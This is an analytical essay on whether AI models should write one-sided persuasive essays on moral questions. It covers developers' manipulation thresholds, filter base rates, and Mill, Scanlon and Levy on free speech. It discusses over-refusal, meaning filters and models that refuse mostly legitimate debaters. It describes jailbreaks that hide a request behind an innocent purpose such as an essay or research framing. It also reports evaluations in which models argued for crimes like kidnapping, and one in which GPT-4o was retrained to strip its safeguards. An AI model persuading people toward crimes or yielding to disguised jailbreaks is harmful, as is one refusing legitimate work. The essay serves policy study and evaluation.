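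The evaluation organisation METR drew mainly on that code for a template that companies can adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that a developer always assesses, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The developer must assess each risk before putting a model on the market and define at least one risk level beyond what its models can currently do. Anthropic's compliance framework covers much the same four risks, so European rules may well explain why it includes manipulation. According to Goldman and Kahn, some members of the European Parliament feared in April 2025 that the code would make tests for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary.

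METR defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers. This is broader than Google's threshold because it doesn't require anyone to talk to the model, so a network of fake accounts could fall under it. It lists persuasion as a possible means, alongside deception and personalised targeting. The definition leaves unclear when one-sided but truthful advocacy, such as an honest campaign for legal euthanasia, becomes "distortion", and a cautious developer might read the term broadly. But an essay for a hospital ethics committee doesn't target a large population or, in most cases, anyone powerful.

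### From a threshold to a refused essay

Whether a company tracks manipulation in its safety framework does not determine how readily its models argue for terrible things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* measured how often models try to persuade when asked. In August 2025, four leading models tried nearly every time on controversial subjects and conspiracy theories, and even the lowest rate on plainly harmful topics was about a quarter. In the next round, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came close to zero on the plainly harmful topics, while Gemini got worse. By then, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework, and Google had recently added manipulation to its own.

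A capability threshold for persuasion doesn't always call for refusing requests for persuasive writing, because the threshold describes what a model can do, while a refusal is one possible response to a particular request. For biological weapons, the two are closely connected because the written answer is itself dangerous, and withholding it removes the danger. Google's manipulation threshold concerns what happens to a person during a conversation. In Google's study, the model pursued a goal that the participant didn't know about. Someone who asks for an essay in favour of euthanasia has chosen the side, knows the essay is one-sided, and can also ask for the opposing essay.

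Participants in Google's control group read cards that were selective and favoured one option, so Google measured its model's effect against the effect of one-sided reading. An essay that argues openly for one side resembles those cards more than it resembles a chatbot with a hidden aim. If a future Gemini reached the threshold, Google could train it not to pursue hidden goals against the people it talks to, and could watch for customers who set up chatbots to do so, neither of which would require Gemini to refuse to write the essay.

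The person who requests an essay may not be the one who reads it. He might post it under a false name, but then the wrong is using the false name, which a usage policy can forbid. A harder problem would arise if a model reached OpenAI's old Critical level for persuasion, because its essays might overwhelm even readers who knew exactly what they were reading. Current models are nowhere near that level, judging by the modest effect of written messages in experiments.

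A more immediate risk comes from how companies measure manipulation. If a test counts every change of mind, a developer can improve its score by making the model worse at arguing, which may be easier than teaching it to argue well without tricks. Also measuring propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative tactics, weakens that incentive, because a model that changed people's minds with a strong, honest case would still score well on that measure. Google already measures both propensity and efficacy, but its framework focuses on harmful outcomes, and it reported the efficacy result when comparing Gemini 3 Pro with the threshold.

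## Can a model tell a debater's request from a propagandist's?

A model can seldom tell a debater's request from a propagandist's by the text alone, because both can ask for the same essay in the same words. Some requests do reveal malicious intent, for instance by mentioning fake accounts. But OpenAI defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of the people responsible, and anyone who hides these from the public can hide them from a model too. Malicious requests are also probably rare, so even if a filter is very accurate, most of the people it refuses could be honest.

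### Why an innocent purpose works as a disguise

A jailbreak is a request written to get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. Many jailbreaks give an innocent purpose for the text, such as an essay assignment, a debate exercise or a role for the model to play. They have worked largely because a useful model has to take purpose into account. A model that ignored purpose would refuse to write a murderer's speech for a novelist or help a teacher explain how a propaganda leaflet worked.

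In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI accepts that the model will sometimes give information under one framing that it would refuse under another. The model should decline to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI considers this less than ideal but thinks it impractical to withhold everything that someone could misuse. It relies on its usage policies and action against accounts to deal with such a thief.

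An admission of bad intent is much better evidence than a claim of good intent. OpenAI wants its model to answer someone who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but to refuse if they add that they need to buy enough explosives. Few harmless people would add that, whereas anyone can claim to be writing an essay. OpenAI also tells the model never to ask about people's intentions to decide whether to refuse, and the answers would be of little use anyway because a propagandist would lie.

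A claim of good intent also becomes less informative once a model relies on it. Suppose that 20 percent of honest users mention a debate when they ask for a one-sided essay, while only 2 percent of malicious users do. Mentioning a debate would then be good evidence of honesty. But if the model started to give debaters fuller answers, propagandists would learn to mention debates too, and the mention would stop being evidence of honesty. This would mainly hurt honest users who hadn't thought to explain themselves.

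### Removing the recipe and keeping the argument

In some jailbreaks, the user requests an essay only to get dangerous instructions. Suppose someone who says they are a student asks for an essay in favour of legalising methamphetamine, with a full account of how to make it. The model can leave out the quantities and temperatures and write the rest. OpenAI's rules forbid a precise recipe in any context but allow a general overview of the drug and its chemistry. The case for legalisation might rest on personal liberty or the failures of prohibition, and neither argument needs a recipe. Since the essay is as persuasive without one, the model doesn't have to work out whether the user is really a student.

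People who worry about propaganda may fear the argument itself. Suppose a seminar on the ethics of war wants the strongest case that killing civilians is sometimes justified. The philosopher Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that Britain might have been justified in bombing German cities while it faced defeat by the Nazis. An extremist group could adapt his reasoning by claiming that its own people face destruction.

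A model could leave out a recruiting group's name, any call to join it, and invented atrocities, which an honest case doesn't need. But the seminar has to examine the reasoning that remains, and a recruiter could use that reasoning too. Removing the step that makes the argument convincing would spoil the essay for both of them. Since editing can't make the argument useful only to the seminar, the developer has to decide whether it is worth the risk.

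### Refusing to help with a crime but arguing for it

Models have been much better at withholding instructions than at withholding arguments. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) measured this in *It's the Thought that Counts*, using 600 statements in six categories. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), their shorter account for the research organisation FAR.AI, gives examples. One category contained harmless opinions, such as a preference for cake over pie, and another contained controversial claims, such as that vaccines should be a personal choice. The worst category contained calls to commit crimes such as kidnapping for ransom.

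The researchers told each model to persuade a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who initially doubted the statement. A separate AI evaluator judged whether each reply was an attempt to persuade. The researchers counted attempts rather than successes because it would be unethical to test whether a chatbot could talk real people into such crimes.

GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 plainly harmful statements, but it refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted persuasion in about 30 percent of the harmful cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. According to Kowal and colleagues, o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were the only models that refused to argue for some of the controversial claims. Their caution is a drawback for debaters, who would want those arguments.

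The instructions in this test presented the task as a research study, which is an innocent purpose. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, the February 2026 follow-up, tested how much this framing mattered for Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for almost all of the harmful statements. When the researchers removed the framing and a line urging the model to try as hard as it could, Gemini still attempted persuasion 75 percent of the time. Making the model more suspicious of research framings would therefore have fixed only a small part of the problem.

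Gemini's results also depended on how much it reasoned before answering. It attempted persuasion in about 90 percent of harmful cases at the low reasoning setting and about 25 percent at the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both. Google had already worked on the problem. After FAR.AI disclosed its first results, a later version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions, but that improvement did not carry over to Gemini 3 Pro.

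A determined propagandist may not need a cover story. Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o to weaken its safeguards, and its refusal rate, which had ranged from 9 to 39 percent depending on the crime, fell to 2 percent or less. Begmuratov partially reproduced the evaluation in early 2026 with four open-weight models, and they tried to persuade users of 85 to 100 percent of the conspiracy theories he gave them.

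This evaluation has two limits as a guide to moral debate. It resembles a company using a chatbot to persuade an unsuspecting customer more than a student asking for an essay, so a model could refuse nearly everything in the worst category and still be a good debating partner. It also can't detect when a model complies but argues more weakly. The AI evaluator agreed with human judges 84 percent of the time about whether a reply was an attempt to persuade, but it did no better than chance at rating the strength of attempts on a 100-point scale.

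### The voter who wants his mind changed

OpenAI gives the example of a father who asks the model to change his vote. A campaigner who wanted to turn such a man against Candidate X could write to the model in the man's voice and send him the reply. The model would receive the same message the man might have written, so a better model couldn't tell which of them wrote it. Because of this loophole, OpenAI doesn't want the model to tailor its case even to a voter who asks for it.

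This reasoning applies to anything people say about themselves, including that they sit on an ethics committee. A model can treat the voter and the impostor differently only if something outside the message distinguishes them, such as a check on who the user is. Otherwise, both must get the same answer. Whether that answer should be a refusal depends on how much the impostor would gain from help and how much the voter would lose from a refusal.

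The impostor would probably gain little from a personalized message. Information about the listener added only 0.4 points in the large 2025 persuasion experiments, and OpenAI already lets the model write the general case for Candidate Y, which the campaigner could send to the same man. On current evidence, the rule seems to hurt the honest voter more than the impostor, because the voter wanted objections to his own reasons. This could be different for a message built around a bereavement or some other private matter, which the experiments didn't test.

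Models have also had trouble following this rule. *SpecEval*, the 2025 audit of how well models follow their developers' guidelines, gave GPT-4.1 an average score of 79 percent but a lower score for avoiding political manipulation.

### Disclaimers and copied text

A developer could try to serve both users by having the model write the argument with a warning attached. OpenAI rightly rejects this for ISIS pamphlets, because a recruiter can remove the warning before sharing the pamphlet.

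A note that an essay argues only one side can still help a seminar, whose members will read the note and may then ask for the opposing essay. But the propagandist's readers need the note most, and he will have removed it. The model could instead put qualifications in every paragraph, which would make them tedious to remove. That is weakened compliance, however, and it would leave the seminar with a poor essay, while a propagandist could spend an hour editing his into a good one.

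### A million requests

A filter that is right 99 percent of the time can refuse far more honest people than propagandists. Suppose, for illustration, that people send a model a million persuasive requests, and 1,000 of them (0.1 percent) are malicious. A filter that catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the rest would refuse 990 malicious requests and 9,990 honest ones.

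The filter stops 990 malicious requests and misses 10. It also refuses 1 percent of the 999,000 legitimate requests, or 9,990. Legitimate users therefore receive 91 percent of its 10,980 refusals. That share changes a great deal if malicious requests become rarer or more common, even if the filter stays the same.

| Malicious share of requests | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of refusals that fall on legitimate users |
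|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 10% | 99,000 | 9,000 | 8% |

A filter that catches nearly all malicious requests will still refuse mostly legitimate ones if its rate of wrongful blocking is higher than the share of requests that are malicious. If 0.1 percent of requests are malicious, the filter would have to block fewer than about one in 1,000 legitimate requests for most of its refusals to be correct.

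Nobody has published the true share for persuasive requests. Anthropic's figures from before the 2026 midterms suggest that about 0.4 percent of conversations about elections broke its rules, if its rates for violations and for election topics are comparable. At that rate, 72 percent of the requests the example filter refused would come from legitimate users. This rough estimate leaves out operators whose requests looked innocent.

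Even with these percentages, 99 out of 100 honest people in the example get their essay. Whether it is acceptable to block about ten legitimate requests for each malicious one depends on the harm the malicious one could lead to. It might well be acceptable if the request were for help with making a pathogen, but it is much harder to justify for an essay that a propagandist could quickly get from another model.

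The mistakes may also be concentrated on a few subjects. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests are legitimate requests to defend one unpopular position, and they account for half of the wrongful refusals. The filter would then block a quarter of those requests but only about one in 200 of the other legitimate ones, a difference that an overall error rate of 1 percent would not show.

A developer can improve these odds by being stricter only where malicious requests are more common. Among accounts that already show signs of coordination, perhaps one request in ten is malicious, and about 92 percent of the same filter's refusals would then be correct. If the developer applied the filter to everyone, most of the people it blocked would have done nothing suspicious.

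### What Anthropic's election tests can show

In April 2026 Anthropic published results from a test of 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8 percent of the time, which is about one mistake. Testing both kinds of prompt is sensible because a model that refused everything would score only 50 percent.

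But a test with equal numbers of harmful and legitimate prompts can't show what share of real refusals are mistaken. The filter in the example would block 297 of the 300 harmful prompts and 3 of the 300 legitimate ones, so 99 percent of its refusals in the test would be correct. Among the million requests, only 9 percent of its refusals would be correct. The filter is equally accurate in both settings, but the share differs because half of the test prompts are malicious, compared with one in 1,000 of the million requests.

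Three hundred legitimate prompts is also a small number for measuring rare mistakes. A model that wrongly refused 1 percent of legitimate requests would have about a 5 percent chance of answering all 300, so a perfect score is only borderline evidence against the error rate in the example. Anthropic based its prompts on how people talk to Claude about elections, which makes the test more realistic. Still, a request for misinformation is usually easier to recognise than a propagandist's request for an honest-looking essay.

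In Anthropic's simulated influence operations, Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 did so 94 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, an operator would have a better than even chance of getting at least one inappropriate response from Sonnet 4.6 within 7 conversations, and from Opus 4.7 within 12. In practice, though, a tactic that fails once will probably fail again, and Anthropic may ban the account. The company also adds monitoring and further instructions when it deploys a model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new set of multi-turn election tests.

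Anthropic published no matching score for long conversations with honest campaigners. A volunteer who asks for a speech, then a shorter version, then ten slogans may look like an operator building a campaign in steps. A model that became better at stopping the operator might also start refusing the volunteer.

A company could learn more about such mistakes by reviewing a random sample of the requests its model refuses. Reviewers who read 500 of them could estimate what share came from legitimate users without knowing how common malicious requests are overall. They would sometimes be unsure, since they would be reading the same words as the model, but they could also check the account's other activity.

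## Why might moral debate need the strongest case for every side?

People who have heard only one side of a moral question argued well may be wrong and have no way of finding out. If they are right, they may not understand why. John Stuart Mill made this argument in 1859, and it is still a good reason to hear the best case for most positions that people seriously dispute. It is a weaker reason when a question is nearly settled, or when the case being made attacks the standing of people taking part in the debate. It also doesn't show that a private company has to write whatever a debater asks for.

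### Mill's argument

Mill argues in *On Liberty* that when the authorities or the public silence an opinion, they do damage whether the opinion is true, partly true, or false.

If a suppressed opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct a mistake. Those who suppress it will deny that it is true, but they could be wrong, and Mill accuses them of assuming that they are infallible. By this he means that they decide the question for other people without letting them hear the other side. A man can feel certain that euthanasia is wrong without assuming infallibility, as long as he lets others hear the case for it.

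One objection is that governments act on fallible judgements whenever they levy a tax or go to war, so they may also do so when they suppress a dangerous doctrine. Mill replies that people have reason to trust a belief when critics have been free to attack it and have failed to refute it, and a government that bans the critics removes that reason. He replies in much the same way to those who would ban an opinion as harmful rather than false. Whether an opinion does harm is also open to dispute, and its defenders can't argue that point properly unless they are allowed to argue that the opinion is true. This part of his case is the most relevant to AI developers, who usually defend their restrictions by pointing to harm.

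Mill thinks it is more common for two opposed opinions each to be partly true than for one to be true and the other false. His example is Rousseau, who attacked civilisation when nearly every educated person in Europe admired it. Mill thought Rousseau was further from the truth than his opponents, but right about the value of a simple life and the hypocrisy of polite society, which they had overlooked. He concludes that a minority opinion deserves more encouragement than the majority's, because it probably represents some neglected interest. OpenAI's instruction to give views attention in proportion to their support would give the minority opinion less. On euthanasia, one side might be right about a dying patient's freedom and the other about the pressure that families can put on old people. A committee drafting a law would need to understand both.

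Mill wants people to hear an opinion even if it is false. A student of geometry can learn the proofs without meeting anyone who doubts them, because nothing can be said for the other side. In morals and politics, he estimates, three-quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of answering the case for its rivals. He writes that "he who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Without opposition, people eventually forget even what their own opinion means. Mill's example is the Christians of his day, who sincerely repeated that the poor are blessed but lived by the customs of their country.

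Mill also argues, importantly for AI writing, that people must hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them" and who do their utmost to defend them, not just from their own teachers, who will present the arguments along with refutations. If an important truth has no opponents left, he wants someone to imagine them and supply the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could find.

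Mill doesn't promise that truth will win. He says the authorities put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther, and that a true opinion's only advantage is that people tend to rediscover it. He expects debate to help the calmer bystander rather than convert partisans, who often become more extreme. This bystander resembles a member of a citizens' assembly more than a campaigner.

Mill's argument depends on facts about how people behave. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* (2012) point out that suppressing a known falsehood might sometimes help the truth, and that other values, such as security, can outweigh the spread of true beliefs. His reasoning therefore gives no argument absolute protection.

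### Harm that comes through persuasion

In 1972, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that a state may not cite two kinds of harm as reasons for restricting what people say. The first is the harm that people suffer by coming to hold false beliefs. The second is the harm done by people who acted because someone convinced them that the act was worth doing. If a pamphlet persuades its readers to stop paying a tax, the state may punish them for not paying, but it can't use the unpaid tax as a reason to ban the pamphlet.

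The principle covers reasons for acting but not the means to act. A state may ban a recipe for nerve gas, because the recipe enables people to do what they already wanted to do. A model applies the same distinction when it leaves a drug recipe out of an essay on drug laws but keeps the argument. However, the distinction is not always clear. The MIT notes give the example of someone who tells a robber that a certain bank has poor security, which could be either a reason to choose that bank or a means of robbing it.

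Scanlon based the principle on autonomy. He argued that a state has legitimate authority only if its citizens can accept that authority and still regard themselves as the judges of their own beliefs and reasons. They could not do so if the state withheld arguments to keep them from reaching bad conclusions. The principle therefore mainly protects listeners, and speakers benefit as a result.

Scanlon later changed his mind about this foundation. In *Why Not Base Free Speech on Autonomy or Democracy?* (2011), he calls his appeal to autonomy a mistake because it is implausibly broad. It would rule out laws against false advertising, since they exist to stop people from forming false beliefs. He still accepts the principle for public discourse about how people should govern themselves, but for a different reason. People have an important interest in making up their own minds about such matters,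 and a government with the power to shield them from error would threaten that interest. Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) keeps more of the original theory and uses the 1972 paper to argue for wide tolerance of expression, though he acknowledges that Scanlon has mostly disowned it.

Scanlon now asks how a restriction affects the interests of speakers, audiences and third parties. He thinks a state that banned the film *Brokeback Mountain* for its favourable picture of homosexuality would wrong people partly because they have an interest in shaping their society's informal morals, whether or not any law is at stake. He also mentions an audience's interest in freedom from noise. By this reasoning, a rule against a thousand fake accounts could serve the people deliberating about euthanasia, but a rule against the essay would harm them.

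The legal scholar David Strauss gave the idea its best-known legal form in *Persuasion, Autonomy, and Freedom of Expression* (1991). He defends what he calls the persuasion principle, that a government may not restrict speech because it fears the speech will persuade people to do something harmful. By persuasion he means influence that appeals to reason, so the principle does not protect lies or attempts to rush people into acting before they think. He compares suppressing an argument to telling a lie, since both interfere with a person's control over her own reasoning. He allows exceptions when the consequences would be severe enough.

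### A company is not a state

Scanlon's and Strauss's principles limit governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* describes Scanlon's 1972 theory as a constraint on what the state may do. If ChatGPT declines to write an essay, the user isn't punished and can write it herself or try another model. A company also has some claim to choose what it helps people say, just as a speechwriter can turn down a candidate. OpenAI doesn't ask its users for obedience, so an argument about when citizens can accept a state's authority doesn't apply to it directly.

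Strauss concedes that his principle has a libertarian bias, because it addresses wrongs by governments and neglects comparable wrongs by private parties. Mill, by contrast, thought that social stigma silenced more people in England than the law did, and that for someone who needs other people's goodwill to earn a living, losing it was as bad as prison. But an AI company that declines to help with an essay doesn't punish anyone for holding the opinion, so its refusal is milder than the intolerance Mill had in mind. How much the refusal matters depends on the alternatives. Debate loses very little if one developer refuses and four others write the essay, but if all the leading developers adopt the same rule, people who rely on their models could find the argument nearly as hard to get as if a law had banned it.

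Strauss's comparison with lying applies more directly to companies, because everyone has a duty not to deceive. A model that openly refuses doesn't deceive the user. But if a developer trained the model to write a weak case for euthanasia and present it as the best available, the developer would be steering the user's conclusion without her knowledge. That would be wrong even if she could easily have used a different model.

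### Bentham's essay and Carrie Buck's lawyer

Around 1785 the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote a long essay against punishing sex between men, which was then a hanging offence in England. He never published it, and it first appeared in print in 1978. In 1836 the US House of Representatives adopted a rule that set aside petitions against slavery without discussion, and it kept some form of the rule until 1844. Hardly anyone in either country would now defend the hangings or slavery.

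Respectable opinions have also become disreputable. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a Virginia law for sterilising people whom officials judged to be "feeble-minded". Many scientists, clergymen and social reformers supported such laws, under which American states sterilised some 60,000 people. The historian Paul Lombardo found that the lawyer for Carrie Buck, the young woman in the Virginia case, had once helped to run the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and that he called no witnesses on her behalf. The court therefore heard a strong argument for sterilising her and a very weak one against it. A better defence might not have changed the result, given how popular the policy was, but the one the judges heard gave them little chance of learning how much was wrong with the evidence.

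Mill himself held a respectable opinion of this kind. Elsewhere in *On Liberty*, he defends despotism as a way of governing "barbarians", provided it aims to improve them.

None of this shows that any view a model refuses to defend today is right. People forget the persecuted opinions that deserved to lose. Suppose one generation regards 100 moral views as indecent, and later generations accept five of them. People would remember those five as stirring examples, but a view picked at random from the 100 would have only a 5 percent chance of being one of them. Even later acceptance doesn't prove that a view is true, because later generations also make mistakes.

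The examples do show that conscientious people often misjudge which views are beyond defence. Mill's example was Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor he considered the best and most enlightened man of his time. Marcus Aurelius persecuted the Christians because he sincerely believed their religion would dissolve society. Someone in that position can't pick out the five views in advance. Whether that is a good enough reason to give all 100 a hearing depends on the downsides of hearing the other 95.

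### When a hearing counts as evidence

One possible drawback is that giving a bad view a hearing makes it look respectable. Levy (2019) makes this argument in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position*. No-platforming means keeping someone out of a public debate because other people consider their views dangerous or unacceptable. Its critics usually answer that an audience should hear the evidence and judge for itself. Levy replies that an invitation to speak is itself evidence in the speaker's favor.

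Levy's journal article *No-Platforming and Higher-Order Evidence, or Anti-Anti-No-Platforming* (2019) starts with two friends who split a restaurant bill. One works out that each owes £34 and the other makes it £36. Neither has found an error in the other's sums, but both should become less confident, because the disagreement suggests that one of them has made a mistake. Levy calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how people formed a belief. A university's invitation is evidence of the same kind, since it suggests that the speaker is competent and sincere. If she denies climate change, the invitation misleads people, and refuting her claims doesn't undo the damage, because the university will still have invited her. Levy calls this a powerful consideration in favour of excluding some speakers.

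Levy's argument applies less well to a model that writes whatever side its user requests. Levy says that speakers gain credibility when a prestigious host selects them. A man on a soapbox at Hyde Park Corner has selected himself, so he gains none. An essay ordered from a chatbot is similar, as long as readers know that the chatbot would also have written the opposite essay on request. If the developer makes the model refuse some positions, the fact that it still argues for others begins to look like a sign that those are respectable. Levy's argument is stronger when a user asks an open question, such as what the main views on euthanasia are, because the model then chooses which views to present.

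Peters and Nottelmann (2021), in *Weighing the costs*, reply that exclusion misleads people too. A university that keeps dissenters out gives the public a reason to doubt the remaining consensus, even when it is correct. Levy accepts that speakers can use their exclusion to pose as brave truth-tellers, but he notes that creationists have sought debates with well-known scientists just so they could say the debates took place. He thinks it is partly an empirical question which risk is greater, and the answer may vary from issue to issue. Peters and Nottelmann call the choice a dilemma because nobody has weighed the two sets of costs against each other.

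### Harm to the people under discussion

Some debates are much harder for one side than for the other. In 2002 the disability-rights lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson, who was born with a muscle-wasting disease, debated Peter Singer at Princeton. Singer argues that parents should sometimes be allowed to have severely disabled newborns killed. Some in the disability movement objected because they thought her taking part would help legitimise him. Singer risked losing an argument, but Johnson had to stay civil while defending the worth of lives like her own.

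The philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes a more public harm in *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012). When abuse of a minority is visible and lasting, its members lose the assurance that other people accept them as equals. Jeremy Fantl, as Peters and Nottelmann summarise him, makes a similar point about universities. An invitation shows the speaker respect, and students from a group the speaker demeans are often right to feel betrayed. Mill was probably right that people take offence at any attack they find hard to answer, but that doesn't address Waldron's argument, which concerns people's standing in society and not their feelings.

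A better reply is that this harm depends on where the words appear and what they include. Unlike a poster in the street, an essay written for a seminar reaches only people who asked for it, unless somebody publishes it. An argument can also be made without slurs. The Harvard Political Review's *The Persuasion Principle in Campus Speech* explains why Strauss is cautious about restricting even slurs. Hurtful words may also persuade, so a government could claim to be preventing hurt when it really wants to suppress the argument. Strauss would tolerate a restriction where that risk is low, as it is when a model leaves out the slurs. If the model refused to set out Singer's argument at all, the seminar would lose the reasoning as well.

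Even if this reply is right, a disabled student in that seminar still has the burden of sitting through the discussion. A written case at least lets the group examine the view without making her face someone who holds it, though Mill would say the group learns less that way.

### Sophistry and settled questions

An audience may also be unable to answer a skilled but bad argument. Levy observes that a creationist can beat a biologist in a debate, because winning depends on presentation as much as on substance. The experiments on AI persuasion strengthen this worry, since false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones did. Mill himself thought that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that isn't self-evident.

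If both sides have equally able advocates, their skill should partly cancel out, since a model that can write a sophistical essay can also write the reply. This works less well when a falsehood fits in one sentence and the correction takes a page, so readers need time. A committee with a week to check two essays can judge the arguments far better than a voter who chats with one persuasive model for ten minutes. Forbidding invented facts would also remove the worst sophistry while still letting both sides make their case.

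Some questions may not deserve another debate. When a reader objected that excluded speakers often dispute the evidence used to exclude them, Levy answered that people needn't reopen a question whenever somebody challenges it. Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan, whose argument Peters and Nottelmann discuss, think that academic disciplines rest on shared commitments. Their example is gender studies, which treats it as settled that homosexuality is morally permissible. They would let a university exclude speakers who reject such commitments.

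Mill agrees up to a point. He expected the number of undisputed truths to grow as humanity improved, and he welcomed this. But he thought that people lose something when a truth has no opponents left, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for those opponents. A class could therefore use the best case for slavery even though nobody in it doubts that slavery is wrong.

It is also difficult to decide which moral questions are settled. *Not up for debate* (2026) defines settled issues as those on which only one side has the support of empirical evidence and cogent arguments. The shape of the earth clearly fits this definition, but moral questions fit it less neatly because evidence alone rarely decides them. The wrongness of slavery is surely settled and the permissibility of euthanasia is not, but many questions fall in between, and the people who classify them usually favor one side.

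Peters and Nottelmann cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies, with more than 18,000 participants, on how people judge political information. Liberals and conservatives were equally inclined to rate the same information more favourably when it supported their own politics. There is no obvious reason why the people who write rules for AI models would be free of this bias. This is a good argument for a short list of settled questions, but not for having no list. Even Peters and Nottelmann don't object to excluding speakers known to rely on manipulation or meaningless jargon.

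### Advocacy and incitement

Even when a moral question is open, a speaker can go beyond arguing for an act and urge people to commit it. In a footnote on killing tyrants, Mill says people should be free to argue that tyrannicide is right. He would allow punishment for instigating a particular killing, but only if someone then acted and the instigation was probably connected to the act.

American law makes a similar distinction. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, told a hooded crowd in Ohio that revenge might have to be taken if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law against advocating violence for political ends. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the law punished "mere advocacy", and overruled a 1927 decision that had upheld a similar California law. An annotated text of *Brandenburg v. Ohio*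 explains that Brandenburg's conditional wording fell short of an immediate call for violence.

The court's test, quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, lets a state punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action. The test therefore depends on the speaker's aim, the timing and the probable result.

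| Speech | Aimed at a crime? | Imminent? | Likely to cause it? | Punishable as incitement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay arguing that John Brown was right to take up arms | No | No | No | No |
| Brandenburg's speech | Perhaps | No | Not shown | No |
| Pamphlet urging readers to join a violent group | Yes | Usually not | Depends on the readers | Usually not, though other laws may apply |
| Speaker telling an armed crowd to storm the building in front of it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

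This standard protects some speech that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models won't write, as the pamphlet shows. The companies have good reason to be stricter, because the court was deciding whether Ohio could imprison a man for what he said, while a developer is deciding what its own model should write. A developer can adopt the court's distinction between defending violence and calling for it, and still have its model refuse to write calls for violence that isn't imminent.

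A model couldn't apply the whole test. The request usually shows whether a text urges a crime, but how soon a crime would follow, and how likely it is, depend on who reads the text and when. But if a user says in a live conversation that he is on his way to kill someone, the danger is clearly imminent, and any encouragement could matter. Someone reading an essay normally has time to think and to hear a reply, which is the main reason for tolerating advocacy. The test also suits a single crowd better than the internet, where a text that would persuade almost nobody might still reach the one reader in a million who acts on it.

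### Sincere and pretended opponents

Mill wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them, but a model that argues a side on request is playing a part. Psychologists have tested whether this difference matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive. Each participant learned that two others also favoured a low sum. In some groups, a third person argued for a high one. Some participants believed this was his real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. The researchers scripted identical arguments for both cases. Afterwards, the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case.

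Peters and Nottelmann report that in an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced a devil's advocate gave less consideration to positions opposed to their own. Since the arguments were the same, the difference must have come from what people believed about the person making them. But the experiment had only 47 participants, so it is weak evidence about the size of the difference.

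A second experiment tested whether a devil's advocate does better if he believes what he is saying. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates. The group knew that one of them agreed with his assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but did not know what the third thought. This time the researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that people proposed, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three. Assigning someone the role apparently weakened the effect even when he believed the position. In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that a real difference of belief stimulates people's own thinking, and that they can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending.

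Role-played dissent can still vary in quality. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who criticises a plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop an opposing plan and debate the two. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. The comparison doesn't show how either method would do against a sincere opponent.

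These results suggest that even a good AI-written essay won't give a committee everything Mill wanted, but they don't show that the essay is useless. Nemeth and colleagues had real and pretended opponents make identical arguments, but outside the laboratory a pretended opponent often argues worse than a real one. Peters and Nottelmann expect teachers to distort views they dislike, and they cite three studies, with 2,734 participants, in which people tried to produce arguments against their own opinion. Imagining the perspective of someone who held the opposing view made participants less receptive to that view. A model that wrote the case at full strength might avoid the distortion, even if it couldn't supply a real opponent's sincerity. Many people in the persuasion experiments changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI, but that doesn't show that they thought more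 carefully.

A committee can also hear a strong argument from someone who believes it. A member who opposes euthanasia on religious grounds but writes poorly could have a model draft her case, correct whatever doesn't match her beliefs, and then defend it to the others in person.

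## What happens to a debate when one side is refused or weakened?

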